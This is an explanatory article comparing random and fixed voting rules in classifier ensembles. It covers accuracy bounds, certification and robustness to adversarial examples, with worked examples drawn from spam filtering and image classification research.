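# Random versus fixed voting in classifier ensembles: accuracy on each input and robustness to adversarial attack

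## Fixed votes, random votes and adversarial examples

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling an email as spam or ordinary mail. An ensemble is a set of trained classifiers, called its members, with a rule that combines their answers into one decision. Engineers build ensembles mainly to improve accuracy, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines ensemble learning by that aim. Combining classifiers often works because the members make partly different mistakes.

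A fixed combining rule, such as the majority vote, returns the same answer every time it receives the same input. A random rule may not. For example, it might pick one member at random and return that member's answer. The chosen member will sometimes be wrong when most of the others are right. The argument for accepting these mistakes is that an attacker who cannot predict which member will answer cannot tailor an input to that member. Whether this gain in security outweighs the added mistakes depends on the members, the inputs and the attacker, but when the effects are calculated, the case for randomness is weaker than intuition suggests.

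### How an ensemble reaches a decision

Most rules start from the vote share. Each member has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A label's vote share on an input is the total weight of the members that choose that label for the input. If three of five equally weighted members answer "spam", the vote share of "spam" is 0.6.

The fixed majority rule returns the label with the largest vote share, which with two classes means the label with more than half. A threshold vote replaces one half with another cutoff. For example, a mail provider that especially wants to avoid losing real messages might label a message spam only when the vote share of "spam" exceeds 0.8.

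Members usually compute a score or probability for each class before choosing a label. Another fixed rule averages these scores and returns the class with the highest average, which can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose three members give spam a probability of 0.6 and two give it 0.1. The majority rule returns "spam" by three votes to two, but the average probability of spam is only 0.4, so the averaging rule returns "ordinary mail".

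The random member rule draws one member afresh for each query, with probability equal to its weight, and returns that member's answer. Papers call this a randomized ensemble, a mixture or a Gibbs classifier. Its per-input accuracy, the probability that it labels a given input correctly, is the correct label's vote share, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) computes by adding up the weights of the members that are right. Under the fixed majority rule, per-input accuracy is either 0 or 1. The random rule also needs less computation, because it runs one member per query while a vote runs them all, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives this as part of its appeal. A designer can also draw several members and take the majority among those, a rule intermediate between the two.

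### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. A spammer can make more noticeable changes, and might swap words for synonyms or pad the message with harmless words.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make under a chosen measure of distance. With images, researchers often forbid any single pixel value from changing by more than ε, or limit the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. Without a budget, the test would be pointless because the attacker could replace the cat with a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct label.

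Adversarial risk puts the budget and the error rate together. The definition in Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, covers fixed and random rules alike. For each input x with correct label y, consider every altered input x′ within distance ε of x, find the one at which the rule is most likely to err, and average that probability over the data:

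adversarial risk = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ within ε of x of P(the rule mislabels x′) ]

The probability inside the brackets is 0 or 1 for a fixed rule, and one minus the vote share of the correct label at x′ for the random member rule. Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible for a neural network, so experimenters run a particular attack and report robust accuracy, which is the accuracy under that attack. A weak attack misses the worst x′, so robust accuracy is an upper estimate of one minus the adversarial risk, and a defence can look good merely because the attack was weak.

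How close an attack comes to the maximum depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including every member of the ensemble and its weight. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels or scores the system returns. Few real attackers have white-box access, but according to NIST, white-box attacks are still studied because they test a system against the worst case.

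In the threat model of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, even a white-box attacker neither knows nor can manipulate the random draw. The attacker fixes x′, then the system draws a member, and that member labels x′. Every advantage of randomness depends on this order, and Dbouk and Shanbhag call the independence of the draw from the input "crucial". If the attacker could see the draw first, they could prepare a different x′ for each member and submit the one for the member drawn.

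This assumption is easy to break by accident. If a system chose its member by hashing the input, the choice would look random to users, but an attacker who knew the hash function could work out in advance which member would answer. An attacker might also modify the source code of the random number generator, which NIST lists as a possible target.

### One input, five members

If five equally weighted members all label an input correctly and an attacker can make one change to that input, the result depends on how many members the change fools.

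| Members fooled | Fixed majority: probability of error | Random member: probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

If the change fools two of the five members, the majority is still right, three votes to two, while the random rule errs with probability 0.4. If it fools three, the majority is always wrong and the random rule errs with probability 0.6. Fooling the third member therefore raises the attacker's chance of success from 0 to 1 against the fixed majority, but by only 0.2 against the random rule.

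So neither rule is safer in general, because the result depends on the data set. Suppose the worst change within the budget fools two of five members on seven inputs out of ten, and three members on the other three inputs. The adversarial risk of the fixed majority is 0.3, and that of the random rule is (7 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.46. If the proportions are swapped, the risks are 0.7 and 0.54. In this example, randomness helps only when the attacker can fool a majority of the members, but not all of them, on most inputs.

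How many members a single change can fool depends on how similar the members are. Attacks built against one model often work on another, which researchers call transferability. If the same change fools all five members, choosing one at random gives no protection. If each member instead has its own weak spot and no single change fools two of them, a member used alone errs every time it is attacked, the random rule errs with probability 0.2, and the fixed majority never errs. An attacker who could see which member was drawn would also beat the random rule every time.

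### From spam filters to neural networks

This first mattered in spam filters. According to NIST, two groups showed in 2004 that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers then common in these filters. Such classifiers add up weighted features of a message and compare the total with a cut-off. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues suggested placing the boundary between the classes partly at random, but they didn't test the idea. Biggio, Fumera and Roli took it up in 2008 in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*.

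Biggio and colleagues measured how much it helps to keep the draw secret. They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that ran 619 checks on each message and compared the sum of their scores with a threshold. They computed 100 alternative sets of weights for these checks and had the filter use one set, drawn with equal probability. The simulated spammer incurred a penalty for lowering a message's scores, and did so whenever the gain from getting through exceeded the penalty. With no attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% against a spammer who knew which set was in use, and 11.21% against one who knew all 100 sets and their probabilities but not which had been drawn. Secrecy thus prevented a bit under half of the increase in missed spam. The researchers altered the scores directly instead of rewriting emails. They also did not test a fixed vote over the 100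 sets, so the result supports hiding the draw but does not show that a random draw is better than a fixed vote.

A test by Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, has the same gap. They reduced 2,000 emails, half of them spam, to 20 numerical features each. One defence was a single filter that used all 20 features. The other alternated randomly between two filters, each using ten features picked at random, with possible overlap. For each defence, they computed the most damaging shift in the feature values, with a penalty on large shifts.

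| | One filter, all 20 features | Random alternation, two filters of ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | 98.4% correct | 96.2% correct |
| Under attack | 66.1% correct | 86.8% correct |

Alternating between the two smaller filters lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without an attack and raised it by 20.7 points under attack. Taken at face value, these figures mean that alternation improves overall accuracy once about a tenth of the mail resembles the attacked set. But the two defences differ in their features as well as their randomness. The natural control would have been to average the scores of the two smaller filters. Since both are linear, the average is another linear filter with its weight spread differently over the features, and it might have resisted the attack too. Colbaugh and colleagues described the work as preliminary.

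Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) built on this method in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. They trained ten classifiers on different subsets of features, added noise to the training data, and for each query summed the scores of a randomly chosen third of the classifiers. A black-box attack that succeeded every time against a single standard classifier succeeded 32.49% of the time against this system and 35.63% of the time without the random selection. Accuracy on clean data was 96.5% either way. Nearly all of the protection came from parts of the design other than random selection. The three-point difference is also uncertain, since the data were 600 artificial points, half of them malicious, and the difference amounts to about nine inputs at most.

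Meanwhile, other researchers had studied what probability to give each member. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, presented a theorem that switching uniformly at random is optimal if the members are equally good or the attacker adapts well, and nearly optimal when these conditions hold only roughly. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, found that with two classifiers, the defender should usually either pick between them with equal probability or always use the more accurate one. As the more accurate classifier's lead grows, the best probabilities mostly jump from the first option to the second instead of shifting gradually.

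Whether it is better to choose between two classifiers at random or use a fixed one depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts an input to beat one chosen classifier. Let p be the probability that the defender draws that classifier, and Δ the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. In the model, the attack always succeeds against the target and carries over to the other classifier with probability 1 − Δ, so the defender's error is p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ). Because the attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely to be drawn, the defender does best with p = 1/2, which gives an error of 1 − Δ/2. An indiscriminate attack tampers with a broad class of inputs without being tailored to a classifier, so hiding which one will be used helps little, and random selection mostly adds the weaker classifier's mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li consider most spam closer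 to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, which aims at particular people, closer to a targeted one.

Choosing between two filters with a fair coin can help very little. If the filters disagree on 10% of mail, a targeted attack still succeeds with probability 0.95, compared with 1 against a single filter. Accurate classifiers seldom disagree, so in this model random choice helps less when the members are more accurate, though Vorobeychik and Li do not recommend using bad classifiers. Their estimate of the gain is somewhat doubtful because it uses disagreement on ordinary inputs to stand for disagreement on attacked ones. Two members can agree on almost all ordinary mail and still be fooled by quite different changes. The model also assumes that the attacker targets one classifier at a time. An attacker who found a single input that fooled both would succeed whichever one the coin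 chose.

Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues (2016), still working on spam and malware, pointed out that attackers in both fields already randomize, for instance by padding malicious code with random bytes to hide known exploits. By then researchers were turning to neural networks. In 2013 two groups had independently shown how to find adversarial examples efficiently by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, applied random voting to neural networks. They reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains a network on adversarial examples and reached 0.42. Two years later Dbouk and Shanbhag built an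 attack specifically for random ensembles, and under it the accuracy of ensembles trained by Pinot's method fell below that of a single adversarially trained network.

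## Calculating accuracy on each input

With two classes and no attack, the accuracy of either rule on an input depends only on p, the share of votes for the correct label. The random member rule is right with probability p, and the fixed majority rule is right whenever p is above one half. If p is exactly one half, the vote is tied, and most of the theory counts a tie as an error.

Accuracy on a data set is the average of these per-input accuracies. Either rule can be more accurate, as two sets of three inputs show.

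| Values of p on the three inputs | Random member | Fixed majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

A fixed vote always outputs the majority's answer, so compared with a random choice it gains 1 − p in accuracy on inputs where the majority is right and loses p where the majority is wrong. In the first set, the vote gains 0.1 and 0.4 on two inputs and loses 0.4 on the third, for a net gain of 0.1 over three inputs, or 3.3 percentage points. In the second set, it gains nothing on the one input the majority gets right, because the members are unanimous there, and it loses 0.4 on each of the other two.

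The random rule's accuracy on a data set is the weighted average of its members' accuracies. Without an attacker, it can never be more accurate than its best member, so a designer who cared only about this accuracy would give that member all the weight. A vote can be more accurate than every member. For example, if three members each get a different one of three inputs wrong, each is 66.7% accurate, but their majority vote is right on all three.

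### Why the vote usually wins

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n voters choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability a, and that their errors are independent. For odd n, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters from n. If a is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. If a is below one half, it approaches 0. Twenty-five independent classifiers that are each 70% accurate would give a vote that is right about 98% of the time.

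Independence means that one member's error on a randomly chosen input doesn't change the probability that the others err on it. Trained classifiers rarely meet this condition, because they learn from similar data and have difficulty with the same inputs. Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019), in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)*, model this dependence by assuming that all members classify a share of easy inputs correctly and that their errors on the rest are independent.

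Correlated errors can make a vote much less accurate than its average member. If 25 members are each 70% accurate overall and all of them are right on the easier half of the inputs, each is right on only 40% of the harder half. A majority vote is then right on about 15% of the harder half, so its overall accuracy is about 58%. With the same individual accuracies, the vote would be 98% accurate if the members' errors were independent, and 70% accurate if the members were exact copies.

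This seldom happens in practice. Cornelio and colleagues generated decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines with random settings, and tested votes among them on 22 standard data sets. They measured the F1-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. With five members, the average member scored 0.860 and the vote scored 0.889. With fifty, the average member scored 0.863, the best single member 0.866 and the vote 0.907. A rule that picks a member at random would score roughly the members' average, so voting with fifty members improved on it by about 0.04.

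These gains are much smaller than they would be if the members' errors were independent. On a two-class problem, a vote of fifty independent members, each right 70% of the time, would be over 99% accurate. The real members evidently made many of the same mistakes.

A condition weaker than independence, which *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) calls competence, explains why. It roughly requires that inputs on which most members are right outweigh inputs on which most are wrong, including among close votes. When an ensemble is competent, the majority's error is never higher than the members' average error. Competence holds broadly in the ensembles tested in that paper. The second set of three inputs above violates it, because narrow majorities are wrong on two inputs and right on none.

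### The factor-of-two bound

Even an incompetent ensemble has a limit on how much voting can hurt. The fixed majority's error is at most twice the random member rule's error. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, prove this one input at a time:

1. If the majority is right on an input, its error there is 0, which cannot exceed twice the random rule's error.
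2. If the majority is wrong, members with at least half of the weight are wrong. The random rule errs with probability at least one half, and twice that is at least 1, the majority's error.
3. The inequality holds on every input, so it also holds on average.

To see when the bound is tight, it helps to have an exact equation. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, split the random rule's error according to whether the vote is right. Let r be the random rule's overall error, r₀ its error on the inputs the vote gets right, and r₁ its error on the inputs the vote gets wrong. Then

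majority error = (r − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

The majority's error equals 2r when r₀ is 0 and r₁ is one half, that is, when the members are unanimous whenever the vote is right and evenly split whenever it is wrong. With five equally weighted members, a wrong majority needs at least three, so r₁ is at least 0.6 and the majority's error is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times r. The second set of inputs reaches this limit, with a random error of 40% and a majority error of 66.7%. With 101 equally weighted members, the limit rises to 1.98 times r.

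*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) describes the ensembles that reach the factor of two as pathological. At the opposite extreme, as Germain and colleagues point out, slightly more than half of the weight is right on every input, so the random rule errs almost half the time and the vote never errs. The bound then guarantees only that the vote's error is below about 100%.

The bound is this loose because it ignores how members' errors overlap. Two later bounds take pairs of members into account. One is four times the probability that two independently drawn members are both wrong. The other, the C-bound, also uses d, the probability that the two members disagree. When r is below one half, it limits the majority's error to 1 − (1 − 2r)² / (1 − 2d). The results for the two sets of inputs above are as follows.

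| | p = 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | p = 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual majority error | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Twice the random error | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Four times the joint error | 70.7% | 96.0% |
| C-bound | 70.4% | 88.9% |

The C-bound is the lowest of the three bounds when members disagree at least as often as the random rule errs. Otherwise, the factor-of-two bound is the lowest. In the first set, the members disagree 38% of the time and the random rule errs 36.7% of the time, so the C-bound is the lowest by a small margin. None of the three is close to the actual error in that set.

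### Between one draw and a full vote

Suppose a system takes the majority of k random draws for each query. If k is odd and the same member can be drawn more than once, the probability of a correct answer is

Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2.

This is Condorcet's formula, but with an assumption that is much easier to guarantee. Condorcet needed different members to make independent errors across inputs. Here the input is fixed and only the draws must be independent, which the designer can ensure. The formula is therefore exact no matter how correlated the members are. It also applies to votes over noisy runs of one model, which a later section covers.

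| Draws per query | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 | Average over p = 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | Average over p = 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 66.4% | 54.5% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 43.6% |
| Fixed majority | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Drawing more members moves accuracy on an input toward 1 if p is above one half and toward 0 if it is below. The effect is weak when p is close to one half. At p = 0.51, a majority vote of 25 draws is right only about 54% of the time. A system that draws a few dozen members therefore behaves like a fixed vote on inputs where the vote is lopsided and almost like a coin toss where it is close.

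Drawing distinct members speeds this up in a small ensemble. If three of five equal members are right, a majority of three draws is correct 64.8% of the time when members can repeat and 70% when they cannot. Drawing five distinct members gives the full vote.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a label can win the fixed vote with a share below one half. Suppose the shares for a photograph of a cat are 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for "fox". The fixed rule is always right on this photograph, and the random member rule is right 40% of the time. Calculating the fixed rule's accuracy on an input now requires knowing both p and whether any wrong label has a larger share.

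A value of p above one half still guarantees that the fixed rule is right, because when the vote is wrong, some other label has at least as large a share as the correct one, which therefore has at most half. The factor-of-two bound therefore still holds. But the share of inputs on which at least half of the weight is wrong is now only an upper limit on the vote's error, as *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues, 2021) notes. In the photograph example, 60% of the weight is wrong and the vote is right.

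The binomial formula likewise becomes a lower limit on the accuracy of k draws, because a label can win without an absolute majority. For the cat photograph, the formula gives 35.2% with three draws. The true accuracy is 42.2% if the system breaks three-way ties at random, and it approaches 100% with more draws. Extra draws therefore improve accuracy on this photograph, although the two-class formula implies that they reduce it.

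### Certifying accuracy on future inputs

These calculations assume that the members' errors are known. In practice, a designer sees errors only on a sample of labelled data and wants a guarantee about future inputs from the same source. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") provides such guarantees. The designer sets prior weights on the members before seeing the data, then uses the data to learn new weights. The guarantee weakens as the learned weights move away from the prior weights.

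One standard version works as follows. Let r̂ be the random member rule's error on n training examples and r its unknown error on future inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

kl(r̂, r) ≤ [KL + ln(2√n / δ)] / n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned weights have moved from the prior. Lowercase kl is the same measure applied to two error rates: kl(q, r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − r)]. The certified error is the largest r that satisfies the inequality.

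Suppose the random rule misclassifies 10% of 10,000 examples, δ is 0.05, and KL is 5, which is about the value it takes when all the weight moves from 150 equally weighted members to one. The right-hand side is then about 0.0013, and the certified error is 11.6%.

The traditional approach is to certify an error bound for the random rule first, because its error is an average of the members' errors. The fixed vote's error is harder to bound because it jumps from 0 to 1 on an input when the members that are wrong hold half the total weight. Doubling the random rule's bound gives a bound for the fixed vote, which is 23.2% in the example. The random rule therefore gets the lower bound even though the fixed vote is usually more accurate, so comparing these bounds is a poor way to choose between the rules.

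Doubling can also make the vote itself worse when a designer trains the weights to minimize the certificate. The quickest way to reduce the random rule's error is to put most of the weight on the best few members, which leaves the vote with little diversity. Zantedeschi and colleagues saw this happen in their tests. Certifying a majority of N random draws keeps more members in the vote, but the factor of two remains and the KL penalty grows N-fold.

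Zantedeschi and colleagues avoid the doubling by randomly drawing a complete set of weights, rather than a single member, and taking the vote under those weights. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1 and has one positive parameter per member. For two classes, the probability of error on an input has an exact formula that depends only on the total parameter of the members that are right and the total of those that are wrong. If three of five members are right and every parameter is 1, the drawn vote is right about 69% of the time. If every parameter is 10, this rises to about 92% because the drawn weights stay closer to equal. PAC-Bayes theory then gives a direct guarantee on the average error of these votes. The system is still random, however, and the guarantee does not cover any one vote.

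Leblanc and Germain certify a single fixed vote by reducing the factor of two. Their equation for the majority's error shows that the worst case requires the members to split almost evenly, so they compute how evenly the weights can split. After training, they also adjust the weights to make an even split impossible, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero. Their bound was at least as good as those of the older methods on all 12 data sets. On a data set of motor faults, their bound was 1.4% for a vote with a test error of 0.4%, while the best older method gave a bound of 15.3% for a vote with an error of 3.0%.

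A tight bound can come with a much higher error. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method had a test error of 22.6% and a certified bound of 23.6%, while a variant that used a Dirichlet distribution had an error of 4.3% and a bound of 31.3%. Weights best avoid an even split when one member dominates, so the vote with the tight bound had probably nearly become a single decision tree. A user would be better off with the variant, despite its looser bound.

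Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, return to the Dirichlet approach but draw the weights only once and use the resulting vote for all later inputs. The guarantee holds with high probability over the training data and that one draw. The penalty now depends on how much more likely the drawn weights are under the learned distribution than under the prior. The table gives their average test errors on three data sets, with the certified errors in parentheses.

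| Method | Edible or poisonous mushrooms | Income above $50,000 | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote, factor-of-two bound | 4.6% (12.3%) | 22.1% (46.9%) | 22.4% (47.2%) |
| Fixed vote, bound from 100 draws | 1.1% (11.4%) | 16.2% (41.0%) | 14.5% (30.8%) |
| Random vote of Zantedeschi and colleagues | 1.3% (4.7%) | 22.3% (24.8%) | 14.9% (15.9%) |
| One drawn vote, then fixed | 1.9% (6.0%) | 24.1% (26.8%) | 14.8% (16.0%) |

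On MNIST, fixing the vote barely lowered accuracy or raised the certified error. The certificate there covers the average error of two fixed votes, because the method trains trees on each half of the data and tests them on the other. The MNIST errors are not comparable with Leblanc and Germain's, which come from a different set-up. Fixing the vote did more harm on small data sets. For 306 patients in a study of survival after surgery, the certified error was about 51% for the fixed vote and 42% for the random one, and with two classes a guarantee of 51% is no better than random guessing.

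The income column shows why choosing a method by its certificate is risky. The drawn vote had an error of 24.07% in all ten runs. About 24% of the people in this data set earn more than $50,000, so the vote had probably learned to answer "no" for everyone. Its certificate was still far tighter than that of the 100-draw method, whose vote was about eight percentage points more accurate. All of these guarantees also assume ordinary future inputs, not inputs that an attacker has altered.

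### What users experience

Two rules with the same average accuracy can affect individual users very differently. Suppose the second set of inputs represents three newsletters that a spam filter should let through, and each arrives 100 times. The fixed majority delivers every copy of the first newsletter and blocks every copy of the other two. The random member rule also delivers every copy of the first, but it delivers about 40 copies of each of the others.

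A fixed rule's errors are at least easy to reproduce. If a sender reports a wrongly blocked message, an engineer who runs the filter on it again will see the same result and can correct it. Under the random rule, the filter may let the message through on the second run, so the engineer cannot conclude from one correct result that the problem is gone.

Random voting spreads the errors but makes the answers inconsistent. If it gives one of two possible answers with probability p, two queries with the same input get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% at p = 0.6 and still 18% at p = 0.9. Leblanc and Germain consider this unacceptable in breast cancer diagnosis, for example, because a patient needs one consistent answer and varying ones would erode trust. They add that randomness can make it harder to see how a system reaches its decisions, which matters when checking the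 system for unfair treatment.

Users can also work around the randomness by submitting the same input repeatedly. Someone who submits it 25 times and keeps the most common answer gets the accuracy of the 25-draw vote, which is wrong more often than a single draw where p is below one half. A user or attacker who wants a particular answer can resubmit the input until that answer appears.

Drawing one member at deployment and using it for every query makes the answers consistent. Averaged over that draw, accuracy is the same as under the random member rule, but every user gets the same errors from the chosen member. An attacker who learns which member was chosen only has to attack a single classifier.

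## Checking whether a random choice can beat the best single classifier

A designer who has trained several classifiers can always deploy the best one alone. Choosing one at random makes the answers inconsistent and cannot be more accurate than the best one on ordinary inputs, so it is worth doing only if its adversarial risk is lower than the best classifier's. That depends on how the classifiers' vulnerabilities overlap.

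### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. The attacker wins if the coins match, and the defender wins if they differ. A defender who always plays heads loses every round to an attacker who knows this, but one who flips a fair coin loses only half the time, whatever the attacker does. Any bias helps the attacker. If the defender plays heads 60% of the time, for example, the attacker can win 60% of the rounds by always playing heads.

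Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that a random choice between two classifiers can force an attacker to guess which one will answer. Suppose both classifiers label an input correctly, and the attacker can fool either one within the perturbation budget but can't fool both with the same change. Either classifier used alone errs every time it is attacked on that input. If the system picks between them with a fair coin, the attacker succeeds half the time. With M equally weighted classifiers, no two of which can be fooled by the same change, the attacker succeeds one time in M.

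### The matching penny gap

Real members usually share some weak spots, so the calculation needs two quantities for each input:

- V is the total weight of the members that the attacker can fool separately, using a different change for each if necessary.
- S is the largest total weight that the attacker can fool with one change.

The matching penny gap at that input is V − S. A member that mislabels the original input counts as fooled, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The table shows examples with five equally weighted members.

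| Situation | V | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change fools all five | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only two members are vulnerable, and one change fools both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All five are vulnerable, but one change fools at most three | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All five are vulnerable, and no change fools two | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the gap accounts for the whole benefit of drawing at random:

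random rule's adversarial risk = members' average adversarial risk − average gap

The members' average uses their weights, and the average gap is taken over the data. The proof has four steps:

1. Against a single member, the attacker's best result at an input is 1 if some allowed change fools that member and 0 if none does. The weighted average of these results over the members is V.
2. Averaging V over the data therefore gives the members' average adversarial risk, because it makes no difference whether one averages over members or inputs first.
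3. Against the random rule, a changed input causes an error with probability equal to the total weight of the members it fools. That weight cannot exceed S, and some change reaches S. (With infinitely many members, the attacker may only get arbitrarily close to S.) The worst probability of error at the input is therefore S.
4. The random rule's adversarial risk is the average of S. Since S equals V minus the gap, the identity follows.

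The proof assumes that the attacker knows the members and their weights but not the draw. Its only other assumption is a technical condition that makes the averages well defined. It holds for any number of classes and any kind of classifier. The gap is never negative, so the random rule is never worse than its members' average. That is a low standard, however, because one could deploy the best member instead.

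Subtracting the best member's risk from both sides gives the condition that matters. The random rule beats the best member exactly when

average gap > members' average risk − best member's risk.

For two equally weighted members, let R₁ be the better member's risk, R₂ the other's, and q the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member alone but not both at once. The gap between the members' average risk and the random rule's risk is one half on those inputs and 0 elsewhere, so the random rule's risk is (R₁ + R₂)/2 − q/2. This is below R₁ exactly when q is greater than R₂ − R₁.

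Suppose two networks have adversarial risks of 0.40 and 0.46. Choosing between them with a fair coin beats the first network only if more than 6% of inputs are in the matching pennies position. If 10% are, the random rule's risk is 0.43 − 0.05 = 0.38. If only 4% are, its risk is 0.43 − 0.02 = 0.41, and the designer should use the first network alone.

Uneven weights don't improve on these two options. If the better member has weight w of at least one half, the gap on the matching pennies inputs is 1 − w, and the random rule's risk is R₁ + (1 − w)(R₂ − R₁ − q). This risk is linear in w, so it is lowest at w = 1/2 or w = 1. Giving the better member less than half the weight is always worse than an even split, unless both options tie. Vorobeychik and Li found much the same all-or-nothing pattern in their model of targeted attacks.

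A designer can often show with little computation that a random choice won't help. With two members, the designer attacks each one separately and measures the share of inputs on which both fail. The share q cannot exceed this joint failure share, so if the joint failure share is below the difference in risk between the two members, a random choice cannot beat the better one. If it is above, the designer has to look for changes to the input that fool both members at once.

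This becomes much harder with more members, because the same change might fool any subset of them. Five members have 31 non-empty subsets, and twenty have over a million. A weak joint attack also biases the result in favour of randomness, because it misses changes that fool several members together. This makes S look too small and the gap too large.

### Four points and two lines

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct a small example in which a random choice among linear classifiers beats every single linear classifier. A linear classifier here separates the two classes with a straight line. Half of the data is at one point in the plane, which belongs to class A, and the rest is divided equally among three points of class B. The attacker can move any point by a distance of up to 1.

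The first classifier labels a point "A" if 0.825u + 0.565v + 0.537 is positive, where u and v are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The second is its mirror image, with −0.825 in place of 0.825. A classifier is safe at a point if the point is on the correct side of that classifier's boundary line and more than 1 unit away from it.

| Point | Class | Share of data | First line | Second line | Gap |
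|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 1/2 | safe | safe | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | B | 1/6 | safe | fails | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | B | 1/6 | fails | safe | 0 |
| (0, −2) | B | 1/6 | fails | fails, but to a different change | 1/2 |

Each line fails on two points that make up a third of the data, so each has an adversarial risk of 1/3. The average gap is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Choosing between the lines with equal probability therefore gives a risk of 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

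No single line can have a risk below 1/3. A line that fails at (0, 1) has a risk of at least 1/2, so a line with a risk below 1/3 would have to be safe there and at two or more of the class B points. This leaves two cases to exclude.

- Suppose the line is safe at both upper B points. Their midpoint, (0, 1.1), must then be on the B side and more than 1 from the line. But (0, 1) is only 0.1 away from the midpoint, so it is on the B side too.
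- Suppose the line is safe at (0, −2) and (−2.7, 1.1). Write it as w₁u + w₂v + b = 0, scaled so that w₁² + w₂² = 1. Being safe at (0, 1) requires w₂ + b > 1, and being safe at (0, −2) requires 2w₂ − b > 1. Adding these gives w₂ > 2/3. Being safe at (−2.7, 1.1) requires 2.7w₁ − 1.1w₂ − b > 1, and adding the first condition to this one gives 2.7w₁ − 0.1w₂ > 2, so w₁ is above 0.765. Then w₁² + w₂² is above 1.03, which contradicts the scaling. By symmetry, the same holds for (2.7, 1.1).

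A 5% larger budget would eliminate the random rule's advantage. The smallest change that makes both lines misclassify the point at (0, −2) moves it straight up by 1.05. With that budget, the attacker could raise the random rule's risk to 1/3, the same as each line's.

The advantage is also only over single lines. Points of different classes are at least 2.7 apart, so a fixed vote over the same two lines or a classifier with a curved boundary could be safe at all four points.

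### Members that never fail together, and members that always do

In the most favourable case, every member has an adversarial risk of 1 and the random rule has a risk of 0, so the gap is 1. An example is a data set with a single point at the centre of a circle whose radius is the budget ε. The members are all the linear classifiers that label the centre correctly and whose boundaries just touch the circle. Each one fails only at the point where its boundary touches the circle, but the attacker can reach that point, so its risk is 1. No two boundaries touch the circle at the same point, so if the system draws a classifier uniformly at random, any change the attacker chooses has probability 0 of fooling it.

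This example shows that weak members can make a strong random rule, but only with infinitely many members and an attack budget exactly equal to the radius. With a budget 1% larger than the radius, one change fools about 4.5% of the lines, and with a budget 10% larger it fools about 14%. The example also leaves out an obvious alternative, a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, which would have a risk of 0 because the data set has only one point.

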